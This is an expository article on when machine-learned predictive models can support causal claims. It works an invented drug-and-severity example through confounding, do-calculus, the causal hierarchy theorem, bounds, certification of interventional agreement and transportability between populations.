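# When Learned Models Support Causal Claims About the World

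## Predicting an outcome versus predicting the effect of an action

Machine learning fits a model to past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a patient will recover or a borrower will repay. Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, such as whether a patient would recover if a doctor prescribed a drug, and whether she would recover without it. Both tasks can use the same hospital records and similar algorithms. But a model can predict outcomes accurately and still be wrong about what an action would do, sometimes even about whether it helps or harms.

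*A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2019) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. Prior hospitalization may be a very useful predictor, but no one concludes that hospitals should stop admitting people, because common sense supplies the causal knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Common sense may not help with an unfamiliar drug.

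### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a disease has a severe and a mild form, and half of all patients have each. Doctors give a certain drug to 80% of the severe cases and to 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 40% recover without the drug and 60% with it. Among mild patients the figures are 80% and 85%. The numbers are invented, and for 1,000 patients they produce these records:

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
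|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| All treated | 500 | 325 | 65% |
| All untreated | 500 | 360 | 72% |

The drug helps both severe and mild patients, yet patients who took it recovered less often than those who did not, 65% against 72%. This is because 400 of the 500 treated patients had the severe form. If the hospital treated everyone, 300 of the 500 severe patients and 425 of the 500 mild ones would recover, or 72.5% overall. If it treated no one, 60% would recover.

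Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the action and the outcome, which can make their association differ from the action's effect. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome if everyone were treated minus the mean outcome if no one were. In this example, it is 72.5% minus 60%, or 12.5 percentage points.

A model that saw only treatment and recovery would predict a 65% recovery rate for treated patients and 72% for untreated patients. Both forecasts are correct, since a treated patient picked at random does have a 65% chance of recovery. But it would be a mistake to take the gap between the two rates as a reason to withhold the drug.

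A harmful treatment can also look beneficial. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical drug that doctors prescribe mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease show. Survival is 74% among those who take the drug and 32% among those who do not, but it would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

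### Setting a variable instead of observing it

To say precisely what "if the hospital treated everyone" means, one needs a description of how the records came about. A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its direct causes and from chance. Write Z = 1 for a severe case, X = 1 for treatment and Y = 1 for recovery. One model that produces the table is:

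- Z ← 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X ← 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U₃ < r(X, Z), otherwise 0

Here r(X, Z) is the recovery rate of the patient's group, and the three U's are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for everything the model leaves out. The arrow in each equation means that the right-hand side produces the left, not the reverse. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, in this case Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

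An intervention is a change to the equations. Treating everyone means replacing the line for X with X ← 1 and leaving the other two lines unchanged. The notation for this is do(X = 1), and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the recovery rate in the altered model. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the recovery rate in the original model among patients who happened to get the drug. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions* that intervening changes the system, while conditioning on a variable only narrows attention to some of the cases.

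The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged can fail. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how the outcome is measured. The recovery equation under intervention would then differ from the one that produced the records.

### Computing the effect from records

In practice nobody hands the hospital its equations. It has the table. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show how to get from one to the other when the graph is right. Let P be the distribution in the records and P′ the distribution in the altered model. Two things are the same in both. The share of severe patients does not move, since the drug has no influence on who arrives severe, so P′(z) = P(z). Each kind of patient also responds to the drug as before, so P′(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z). What does change is that treatment no longer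 depends on severity, and therefore P′(z | x) = P′(z). Then:

P(y | do(x)) = P′(y | x)

= Σ_z P′(y | x, z) P′(z | x)

= Σ_z P′(y | x, z) P′(z)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The second line splits the patients by severity, the third uses the independence of treatment and severity, and the last uses the two things that stayed the same. The result, called the adjustment formula, contains no "do", so the hospital can compute it from its records. This gives 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.725 with the drug and 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60 without it.

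The ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), uses the same recovery rates as this sum but weights them differently, and that difference accounts for the whole reversal. Among the treated, severe patients have weight 0.8 and mild ones 0.2, which gives 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The formula is valid when Z satisfies what Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the backdoor criterion. Z must block every path in the graph between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, and it must not contain anything that X affects. Severity meets both conditions. But if doctors also considered frailty and no one recorded it, adjusting for severity alone would leave some of the confounding in place. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanor as this kind of unrecorded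 factor.

Doctors must also treat some patients of each kind and leave others untreated. If every severe patient got the drug, the table would have no row for severe untreated patients. "Treated" must mean one definite thing, and one patient's treatment must not change another's outcome, which is a poor assumption for vaccines.

The ban on adjusting for anything the action affects is easy to break by accident. Hernán and colleagues give the example of maternal smoking and infant mortality. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so a procedure that selects variables by their associations will readily select it. But smoking lowers birthweight, and among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't. An analyst who adjusts for birthweight may therefore conclude that maternal smoking protects low-birthweight babies.

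An effect is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines this to mean that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data must also agree on the effect. Without assumptions, two models that agree on the data can almost always disagree on the effect, a claim that a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues makes precise.

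### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Researchers can test a forecasting model by hiding part of the data, having the model predict it, and counting the errors. This test doesn't work for a drug's effect, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it, so the hidden data never contain the effect. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no metric computed from observational data can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate, even if the data are perfectly measured. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Susan Athey likewise says that more data and more complex algorithms leave some problems unsolved.

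*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) reports simulations in which the share of the outcome's variation a model explained had very little to do with how close it came to the true treatment effect. A model that predicted the outcome much worse than another could still estimate the effect better. People in the simulations differed from one another far more than the treatment changed any of them, so a model gained predictive accuracy mostly by learning about the people.

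*2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an algebraic example of the same gap. A person's outcome is a known baseline plus the treatment's effect times the amount of treatment, and a perfectly calibrated model forecasts 2 for someone whose baseline is 1. The effect must be +1 if past treatment averaged 1, but −1 if it averaged −1 (on a scale where zero is some reference level). A decision-maker with the wrong belief about past treatment infers the wrong effect from the correct forecast, reverses a good decision, and makes the expected outcome worse.

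The hospital could make a similar mistake. Suppose its model uses only severity to predict recovery. It would give a severe patient a 56% chance, because 80% of severe patients got the drug and 60% of those recovered, while 40% of the rest did. A doctor might consider 56% acceptable and skip the drug, leaving the patient with a 40% chance. As *From algorithms to action* explains, outcome predictions in medicine assume that doctors will keep treating patients as they always have. A doctor who changes treatment because of the prediction breaks that assumption.

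### What randomization fixes

In a randomized trial, chance decides who is treated. In the model above, a coin flip replaces the line for X, which removes the arrow from severity to treatment before anyone collects data. The records then come from the altered model, so P and P′ coincide, and a plain comparison of the two groups estimates the effect. With 500 patients in each group, about half of each group would be severe cases, and the recovery rates would be near 72.5% and 60%. The great attraction of randomization is that it would also balance frailty and causes nobody has thought of. Hernán and colleagues call it the best way to reduce dependence on causal knowledge, though they add that trials are often infeasible, too slow or unethical. A trial also estimates the effect of being assigned the drug, which is weaker than the effect of taking it if patients skip doses, and it does so for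 the people enrolled, who may differ from patients elsewhere.

Even a perfect trial leaves counterfactual questions open. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the do-notation, sorts questions into three levels, with counterfactuals as the third. The first level, association, covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as whether a symptom suggests a disease. The second, intervention, covers what will happen if someone acts, such as whether a headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what caused the outcome in a particular past case, such as whether the aspirin made the headache go away.

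Wang and colleagues repeat an example of the last difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. As a policy, saying heads is worth as much as saying tails, but given that this flip landed tails, saying tails would have won you $10,000.

A trial can't determine whether a particular severe patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In a trial of severe patients, 60% recover with the drug and 40% without. The drug may rescue 20 patients in every 100 and harm none, in which case two thirds of those who recover on it would have recovered anyway. Or it may rescue 60 and prevent the other 40 from recovering, in which case nobody who recovers on it would have recovered otherwise. Both possibilities fit the results because each patient is either given the drug or not, so the trial yields only one of the two outcomes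 for each person. The equations above imply two thirds, but only because the same U₃ determines recovery with and without the drug, which no trial could confirm. The intervention rung is enough for deciding whether to prescribe the drug on average.

### When a prediction is enough

Plenty of decisions need no causal estimate at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella with a policymaker in a drought who wonders about paying for a rain dance. Both care about rain. If π is the payoff, x the action and y the outcome, the value of a little more of the action is

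dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y)(∂y/∂x)

The term ∂π/∂x is the direct value of the action, which depends on y, so estimating it requires a forecast of y. The term ∂y/∂x is the action's effect on the outcome. Carrying an umbrella does not affect rain, so ∂y/∂x is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. A rain dance has no value except through its effect on rain, so the decision to perform one depends on ∂y/∂x. Prescribing the drug is like the rain dance because its value also comes from its effect on the outcome.

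Their real example is joint replacement among older Americans. Surgery is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to benefit, so they used insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after the operation. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. They estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients of median risk instead would avert 10,512 futile surgeries and redirect $158 million a year, but would also delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

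The example depends more on causal assumptions than its label suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because surgery itself can cause them. They also had to check whether the riskiest patients might gain most from surgery, and found no sign of this in indicators such as doctor visits for joint pain. A forecast was enough because they already had a fair idea of what the surgery does.

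Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*: prediction suffices when decision-makers already know how their decisions change outcomes. Games are an extreme case. Hernán and colleagues note that a program that plays Go can predict the result of any move because the rules are known and it can play as many trial games as needed.

Many systems in use fall in between because they rank people by risk to decide who gets help. Raji and colleagues describe a questionnaire that American cities adopted to rank homeless people by vulnerability, roughly the chance of returning to homelessness without further housing support. Ranking by need protects the worst-off, and baseline risk is easier to estimate than an effect. But when places are scarce, ranking by expected benefit does more good on average. In the drug example the two rankings agree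 because severe patients fare worse without treatment and also gain more from it, 20 points compared with 5 for the others. If severe patients gained only 2 points, the two rankings would put different patients first, and choosing between the rankings would be partly a question of values.

Non-causal models can still be useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, called overstated a psychiatry article's suggestion that such models might be futile or even harmful. They argued that a clinical risk model estimates a person's probability of an outcome, and its inputs need not be causes. That seems right, as long as nobody reads the risk score as advice about treatment.

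### Where causal knowledge might come from

Several kinds of model now invite such a reading. A risk score estimates the probability of an outcome from a person's recorded traits. Some predictors learn from several environments at once, such as different hospitals or years. Agents learn by trial and error to reach goals. A causal foundation model is a network pretrained on many simulated causal systems to estimate effects from a new dataset. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. The distinction between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) applies to all of them. *Everything Is Prediction*, which otherwise treats prediction as the basic object of machine learning, concedes that even a very accurate estimate of the first does not give the second without further assumptions.

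Researchers disagree about how a model that predicts outcomes could also come to predict the effects of actions. Bareinboim and colleagues hold that causal knowledge has to enter as explicit assumptions, such as a graph, which can then be combined with data to estimate effects. Another view is that a relation is likely to be causal if it holds across different hospitals, years and populations. Others argue that an agent that keeps acting well when its surroundings change must have learned a causal model of them, even if no one built one in. Proponents of causal foundation models argue that a network can learn to estimate effects by practicing on simulations, where the programmer knows every true effect and can use it to correct the network's estimates. A fifth view is that a language model can acquire causal knowledge from text, because people have already written down much of what they know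 about causes in trial reports and everyday advice.

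## The view that causal conclusions need causal assumptions

Suppose the hospital in the drug example had never recorded severity. Its records would show only that half the patients took the drug, and that 65% of those who took it recovered, compared with 72% of those who didn't. Pearl, Bareinboim and others hold that nobody could determine the drug's effect from such records, however many there were, without also making an assumption about how the records came about. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he believes systems cannot do if they learn only associations. Wang and colleagues, who compare three mathematical frameworks for causal inference, also start from the premise that causal inference needs more assumptions than the study of associations.

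### Different models, same records

One model that fits these records is the confounded one from the previous section, in which the drug's effect is +12.5 points. Another model leaves severity out:

- X ← 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U₂ < 0.72 − 0.07X, otherwise 0

In the unconfounded model, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, and the drug lowers every patient's chance of recovery from 72% to 65%, an effect of −7 points. In both models, half of all patients get the drug, and 65% of the treated and 72% of the untreated recover. More patients would make the hospital's estimates of these percentages more precise, but no statistical test could tell the models apart, because the percentages are the same in both. The hospital would prescribe the drug only if it believed the confounded model.

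The records do exclude some effects. If everyone took the drug, the half who take it anyway would still recover at a rate of 65%. What nobody knows is q₁, the rate at which the untreated half would have recovered with the drug. Similarly, q₀ is the unknown rate at which the treated half would have recovered without it. Then:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5q₁ = 0.325 + 0.5q₁

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5q₀ = 0.36 + 0.5q₀

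Both unknowns lie between 0 and 1. The effect is smallest when q₁ = 0 and q₀ = 1, which gives 0.325 − 0.86 = −0.535, and largest when q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, which gives 0.825 − 0.36 = 0.465. So the drug's effect lies between −53.5 and +46.5 percentage points, regardless of confounding.

For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 points wide, because q₁ adds the untreated share of patients to the width and q₀ adds the treated share. The range also always includes zero, so no one can ever establish from records alone that a drug has any effect. The two models disagree only about q₁ and q₀, which are 0.80 and 0.48 in the confounded model and 0.65 and 0.72 in the unconfounded one.

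### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues generalize the point to all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a given structural causal model, they say a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the given one on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level questions. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost every structural causal model, no level collapses.

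"Almost every" here means all models except a set of measure zero. Bareinboim and colleagues count two models as the same if they give the same answers at all three levels, and they represent each distinct model as a point in a space of finitely many dimensions. The points where a collapse occurs take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. A model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of being one of them. One exception is a model in which a coin flip sets X and Y copies X, where observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual.

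Nature may not draw its mechanisms at random and could favor the exceptions. This possibility somewhat weakens the argument about the step from experiments to counterfactuals, but not the argument about the step from observation to intervention, where there are no exceptions. The proof shows how to build a rival to any model. If some of the model's variables depend on each other, one hidden cause can produce all of that dependence in a rival. In the drug example, the hidden cause would sort patients into four types, such as the 32.5% who take the drug and recover, and would determine both whether patients take the drug and whether they recover. The records would be the same, but the drug would have no effect.

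Even if all the variables are statistically independent, a rival causal model can contain an effect that doesn't show up in the records. In one example, treatment and recovery look like two unrelated coin flips, yet giving everyone the treatment would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. So a lack of correlation doesn't establish that there is no effect.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) later proved a version of the theorem that does not depend on a notion of volume. The proof uses the fact that the hypotheses statistical tests can verify, given enough data, correspond exactly to the open sets of a certain topology. The cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set, which contains no nonempty open set. So no assumption strong enough to license all counterfactual conclusions from experiments can itself be verified, even by running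 every conceivable experiment.

### Why a larger network does not help

A large enough neural network can approximate any function, but Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* why it would not learn the hospital's equations from the records. They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random numbers. They prove that for any structural causal model whose variables have finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels.

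But training selects a network by how well it fits the records, and neural versions of the confounded and unconfounded drug models fit them equally well. A larger network can represent more models, but that doesn't help training select the right one. The hierarchy theorem therefore applies to neural causal models too. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) reject the broader hope that more data, memory and computation will eventually solve every decision problem.

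*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length can cover all the observational answers, but the interventional answers require a number of bits that grows as n². These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much observation misses in a typical system.

Xia and colleagues also use the ambiguity to test whether an effect is identifiable. They build a causal graph into the networks and train two copies to fit the records, pushing one toward the largest possible effect and the other toward the smallest. If both copies give the same effect, it is identifiable. Given a graph with severity as a hidden confounder, perfectly trained copies would give effects of +46.5 and −53.5 points. If the hospital had recorded severity, both would give +12.5. In practice the copies never match exactly, so the user has to decide how small a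 gap counts as agreement.

### What a causal graph adds

Recording more variables doesn't by itself reveal the causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three on-off variables. In one model, X is a fair coin flip, Z copies X with occasional errors, and Y copies Z with occasional errors. In the other, the copying runs from Y to Z to X. Both models can produce identical records, and in both, X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. Yet if each copying step fails 10% of the time, then when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 with probability 82% in the first model and 50% in the second.

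Graphs that imply the same independences among the recorded variables are Markov equivalent. Independences in data can rule out many graphs, but they cannot distinguish between Markov equivalent ones. Even ruling graphs out this way requires an assumption, usually faithfulness, the assumption that independences in the data reflect missing arrows and not effects that happen to cancel.

A researcher who already knows the direction of the arrows can infer much more from the data. This assumption is fairly modest, since a graph doesn't specify the size or shape of any effect. Pearl defends such models by arguing that they capture the kind of knowledge empirical researchers have and require no numerical assumptions. If the graph is correct and every common cause is recorded, the data determine the effect of any intervention on the recorded variables. If some common causes are hidden, the data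 determine only some of these effects.

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for finding out which. Depending on the arrows, the rules allow one to ignore an observation, to replace an action with an observation, or to ignore an action. Suppose severity is still missing from the records, but the drug works only by correcting a blood marker M, which the hospital does record. The marker is normal in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, regardless of severity. The recovery rates, again invented, are:

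| Group | Marker normal | Marker abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 73.5% | 39.5% |
| Untreated | 84% | 68% |

These rates are consistent with the overall 65% and 72%. Nothing confounds the drug's effect on the marker, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). Severity does confound the marker's relation to recovery, but only because it influences who gets treated, so adjusting for treatment removes the problem. Half of all patients took the drug, so setting the marker to normal would give a recovery rate of (73.5 + 84)/2 = 78.75%, and setting it to abnormal would give (39.5 + 68)/2 = 53.75%. Putting the two steps together gives the front-door formula:

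P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.75 × 0.7875 + 0.25 × 0.5375 = 72.5%. If no one did, it would be 0.25 × 0.7875 + 0.75 × 0.5375 = 60%. The formula therefore gives the true effect of 12.5 percentage points without any data on severity.

The method assumes that the drug affects recovery only through the marker, and that severity affects the marker only through treatment. No one could tell from the records if either assumption were false, because this graph is compatible with every possible table of treatment, marker and recovery. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends the method to more graphs, for questions where an experiment would be unethical, such as how stress in pregnancy affects the fetus.

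The do-calculus is also complete, which means that if its rules can't produce a formula for an effect, the graph and the records don't determine that effect. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives algorithms for deciding whether an effect is determined.

### Instruments and the shape of equations

Suppose a lottery sends half the doctors a reminder about the drug, and their patients' rate of taking it is 20 percentage points higher than other patients', while their recovery rate is 2.5 points higher. If the reminder affects recovery only through the drug, the drug's effect is 2.5 divided by 0.20, or 12.5 points. The reminder is an instrumental variable, a factor that affects treatment and has no other connection to the outcome.

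An instrument alone is not enough, and Xia and colleagues include its graph among those where the effect is not identifiable. The division above also assumes that the reminder changed treatment equally often for severe and mild patients. If it had changed treatment only for severe patients, recovery would have risen by 4 points, and the same division would have given 20 points, the drug's effect on severe patients alone.

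If we assume the equations have a particular form, data can show which of two variables causes the other. Let X and a disturbance N be independent coin flips with values −1 or +1, and let Y = X + N. Subtracting X from Y leaves N, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is zero when Y is −2 or 2, but −1 or +1 when Y is 0. Since the error depends on Y, a linear equation with an independent disturbance cannot have produced X from Y.

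If X and N were Gaussian, this asymmetry would disappear. Ibeling and Icard cite the general result that observational data determine the entire model when all equations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because these assumptions exclude the alternative models that the theorem allows. For example, a hidden common cause could have produced the same pairs of X and Y without either affecting the other.

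### Whether a single question can escape the theorem

The hierarchy theorem guarantees that observation alone cannot answer every interventional question about a system, but the unanswered questions may not include the one a doctor is asking. Bareinboim and colleagues caution that the theorem does not show that causal inference is impossible in general.

Some questions have good answers without any assumption about confounding. If 95% of patients took a drug and 65% of those who took it recovered, the recovery rate under universal treatment would be between 61.75% and 66.75%. But the recovery rate without the drug could fall anywhere in a 95-point range, so the range for the drug's effect would still be 100 points wide. Without any assumptions, the objection therefore fails for the effect of a yes-or-no treatment on a yes-or-no outcome.

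The hospital can narrow the range with assumptions much weaker than a full causal graph. Suppose it is confident only that its doctors tend to give the drug to patients with worse prospects, with or without treatment. Then the untreated patients would have done at least as well on the drug as the treated patients did, so q₁ is at least 0.65. By the same reasoning, q₀ is at most 0.72. The effect is therefore at least −7 points, and the range of possible effects shrinks from 100 points to 53.5. The hospital still can't say that the drug helps, but it can rule out serious harm on average.

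Wide bounds can also show that a claim is false. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) derives bounds for sequences of decisions that hold under any confounding. It uses them to test digital twins, which are simulations meant to mirror a real system such as a patient. In the drug example, a simulator that predicted 90% recovery under universal treatment must be wrong, because the highest rate consistent with the records is 82.5%. A prediction of 70% would pass the test but might still be wrong.

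### Certifying that the remaining models agree

A decision-maker doesn't need to identify the true model if all the remaining candidates agree about the intervention. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, developed a procedure to certify such agreement. It starts with a set of candidate models that fit the observations, runs an intervention on which some of them disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost would separate the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the results of all permitted interventions up to that cost, including those nobody ran.

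The procedure requires interventions, so it does not get around the hierarchy theorem. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a similar limit. Suppose two candidates fit the observations but disagree on some share of interventions. Then, if the true one is whichever candidate the method handles worse, any method that relies on observations alone will be wrong on average about at least half that share, however much data it has.

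The researchers demonstrated the limit with images of three handwritten digits. One digit indicated which of the other two determined the label, and the label was whether the selected digit was 5 or more. Large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from the answer based on shape 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use color. When one digit in ten had a random color, the rate fell to 3% with enough training images, because the data now contained the missing combinations of digit and color.

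Khanzadeh and colleagues then used the procedure to audit 15 networks, and needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network read the digits. The true description of the network was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and for those images every certificate was correct. Networks are unusually easy to study this way because researchers can edit their inputs as often as they like, whereas a hospital could not intervene on patients so freely.

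The choice of candidates is itself a causal assumption, and the procedure does not detect when that assumption is wrong. Three further networks bypassed an internal component that every candidate relied on. When the permitted interventions included changes to that component, up to 97% of runs ended in an invalid certificate. Twenty additional interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

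## When an effect measured in one population holds in another

Suppose the hospital in the drug example runs a randomized trial, which confirms the effect of 12.5 points. A second hospital cannot run its own trial and would like to rely on this result, but its patients are sicker. Whether a study's findings hold outside the study is the question of external validity. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on the question lists "threats", or things that could go wrong, and rarely states the conditions that would justify applying the findings elsewhere.

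Their theory concerns a source population, where researchers have run experiments, and a target population, where they can only observe. An effect is transportable if the source experiments, the observational data from both populations, and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it in the target. The theory is meant for populations that are partly alike, since the experiments would be useless if the populations had nothing in common, and the result would carry over unchanged if they were identical.

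### Marking where populations differ

The assumptions take the form of a selection diagram, a causal graph that both populations share, with extra nodes called selection variables. An analyst draws an arrow from a selection variable S to any variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, either in its equation or in the chance factors that enter it. Leaving out an arrow is the stronger claim, because it means the mechanism is the same in both. For the two hospitals, an arrow from S to severity but not to recovery would mean that the share of severe patients may differ, but patients of equal severity respond to the drug in the same way.

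Let s∗ be the value of S for the target population, and let P∗ be the distribution there. Then P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s∗). Under Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion, an effect is transportable if the rules of the do-calculus can turn P(y | do(x), s∗) into an expression in which S appears only in terms without "do". The other terms may still contain "do".

This is because each kind of term then has a source of data. A term with "do" but without S describes an experiment that would give the same result in both populations, so the source trial supplies it. Researchers can estimate a term with S but without "do" by observing the target population. Only a term with both would require an experiment in the target.

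The trial's result carries over unchanged if S points only to treatment, as when doctors in the two places prescribe the drug at different rates. The trial assigned the drug at random, so its result doesn't depend on how often doctors prescribe it.

### Age, language skills and a biomarker

Pearl and Bareinboim consider a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York. A third variable, Z, is distributed differently in the two cities, and the right formula for applying the result depends on what Z is.

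Suppose first that Z is age and that New Yorkers are older, so S points to age. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, derive the effect in New York as follows:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s∗) P(z | do(x), s∗)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s∗)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s∗)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

The first line splits people by age. The second drops s∗ from the response to treatment, because the diagram has no arrow from S to the outcome and people of the same age therefore respond alike in both cities. The third drops do(x), because treatment cannot change anyone's age. The result is a transport formula, which weights the effect at each age in the Los Angeles trial by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. Demographers have done this calculation, called standardization, for more than a century, and the diagram shows when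 it is correct.

Now let Z be language skill. Nobody has recorded age, which affects both treatment and outcome, while skill depends on age but affects neither. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers merely acquire the skill earlier, the difference in Z is irrelevant and the formula is

P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by skill would introduce an error here, because New Yorkers and Angelenos with the same level of skill would tend to differ in age. If the cities also differed in age, the trial's result would need to be reweighted by age, but there are no data on age.

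In the third case, Z is a biomarker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. The cities differ in how strongly the marker responds to treatment. The formula becomes

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z | x)

The weights now depend on treatment, since they are the shares of treated or untreated New Yorkers at each level of the marker. The formula requires that nothing confounds the relationship between treatment and marker. If something did, P(z | x) could differ between the cities because the confounding differed, even if treatment affected the marker identically in both.

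### The drug in a second hospital

Suppose 80% of the second hospital's patients have the severe form, compared with 50% at the first, and the hospitals differ in no other way that matters. This is the same as the age example, with severity in place of age. With the drug, 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 65% of the second hospital's patients would recover. Without it, 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 48% would. The drug would therefore raise recovery by 17 percentage points there, compared with 12.5 at the first hospital. If side effects made the drug worth giving to everyone only when it raised recovery by at least 15 points, the second hospital should give it to everyone and the first should not, even though both are relying on the same trial.

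Reweighting by a proxy can make the estimated effect too high or too low. Suppose neither hospital records severity, but both record whether patients complain of fatigue. At the first hospital, 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones complain of it, so the trial would show an effect of 17 points among patients with fatigue and 8 points among the rest. At the second hospital, 68% of patients complain of fatigue, compared with 50% at the first. Perhaps 80% of the second hospital's patients are severe, in which case the drug's effect there is 17 points. Or perhaps only half are severe, but nurses ask about fatigue more insistently, so that 96% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones report it. In that case the effect is 12.5 points. Reweighting by fatigue gives 17 × 0.68 + 8 × 0.32, or about 14.1 points, which is too low under the first explanation and too high under the second.

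In the biomarker case, the drug was supposed to work through a blood marker. The recovery rate is 78.75% with a normal marker and 53.75% with an abnormal one, and the drug raises the share of patients with a normal marker from 25% to 75%. If the second hospital has the same mix of severe and mild patients, but the drug raises that share only to 60%, then 0.7875 × 0.6 + 0.5375 × 0.4 = 68.75% would recover with the drug and 60% without it, an effect of 8.75 points. An analyst who mistakenly used the age formula would give treated and untreated patients the same weights and conclude that the drug does nothing.

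### A diagram with no formula

Sometimes the effect measured in one population can't be used to calculate the effect in another. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives the smallest causal diagram in which this happens. Treatment X affects outcome Y, a hidden factor U affects both, and S points to Y to show that the outcome's mechanism may differ between the populations.

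The proof that no formula exists uses two models that agree on all the available data but disagree about the effect in the target. In both, U is a fair coin flip and X copies U. The expression X ⊕ U equals 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are equal, and S is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. In model A, Y = (X ⊕ U) ⊕ S. In model B, Y = 1 if S = 1 or X ⊕ U = 1, and otherwise Y = 0.

| Situation | Share with Y = 1, model A | Share with Y = 1, model B |
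|---|---|---|
| Source, observed | 0% | 0% |
| Source, experiment setting X to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Target, observed | 100% | 100% |
| Target, experiment setting X to 1 | 50% | 100% |

Without an intervention, X always equals U, so the records contain no cases where the two differ. The source experiment includes such cases, but only for S = 0. The models differ only in the last row, and nobody has data for that row.

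The hospitals would be in this position if the second one did not record severity and gave different follow-up care, which might change how patients respond to the drug. The first hospital's trial would then not help, and the second hospital would have only the 100-point range from its own records. If it did record severity, it could apply the adjustment formula to its own patients without using the trial. An effect can also fail to transport when the outcome's mechanism is the same in every population. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2016 article gives an example in which the populations differ in Z and an unmeasured factor influences both Z and the outcome.

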